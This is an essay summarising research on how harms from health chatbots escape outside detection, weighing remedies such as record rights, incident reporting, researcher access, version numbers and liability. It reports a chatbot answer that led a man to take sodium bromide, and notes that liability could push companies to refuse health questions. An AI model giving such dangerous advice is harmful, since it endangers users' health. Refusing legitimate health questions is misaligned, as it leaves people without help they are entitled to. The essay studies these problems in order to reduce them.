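A chatbot's operator can monitor its conversations, but outsiders usually can't. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this prevents anyone else from detecting and correcting harm. It describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and was hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors learned about the chatbot only after days of treatment and couldn't retrieve the conversation.

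A chatbot conversation is normally visible only to the user and the company, whereas doctors record their advice in the patient's chart and a harmful drug can lead to an adverse-event report. The user may also never connect a late diagnosis with a reassuring answer from weeks earlier, and so never make a complaint that someone could investigate.

Users can save their conversations and share them with researchers, as those in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study did, but these collections rarely include what happened to the users' health afterwards.

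DeVerna and colleagues propose several remedies:

- Users get a legal right to their own health conversations, so that they can show them to a doctor.
- Companies and users report harmful exchanges to a system like the one for drug side effects.
- Independent researchers get continuing access to the systems in use, in every language those systems serve.
- Chatbots treat health questions as a separate, higher-risk category and answer them only from sources vetted by medical bodies.
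- Lawmakers extend malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance.

The right to one's own records seems the easiest to justify, because it requires no new judgement about what counts as harm. Incident reports would show patterns but not rates, since nobody would know how many similar conversations ended well. Giving researchers access to conversations could supply that number. DeVerna and colleagues note that platforms have complied poorly with existing European access rules, and that access to health conversations needs strong privacy protection. They also cite evidence that chatbots' health answers are substantially less accurate outside English, so language coverage matters.

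The other two proposals have larger drawbacks. Relying on vetted sources would exclude most clinic advertising but leave more questions unanswered, as happened with the Japanese cancer chatbots. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent harm but could make them refuse health questions from people who can't afford a doctor.

Gorijavolu and colleagues add a request for a stable version number for each consumer chatbot and a public record of changes that affect health answers. Without version numbers, an outside team that finds a dangerous answer in March and can't reproduce it in April can't tell whether the company fixed the fault or the answer just varied. They also want legal protection for researchers who test the public product at scale, which companies' terms of service now restrict.
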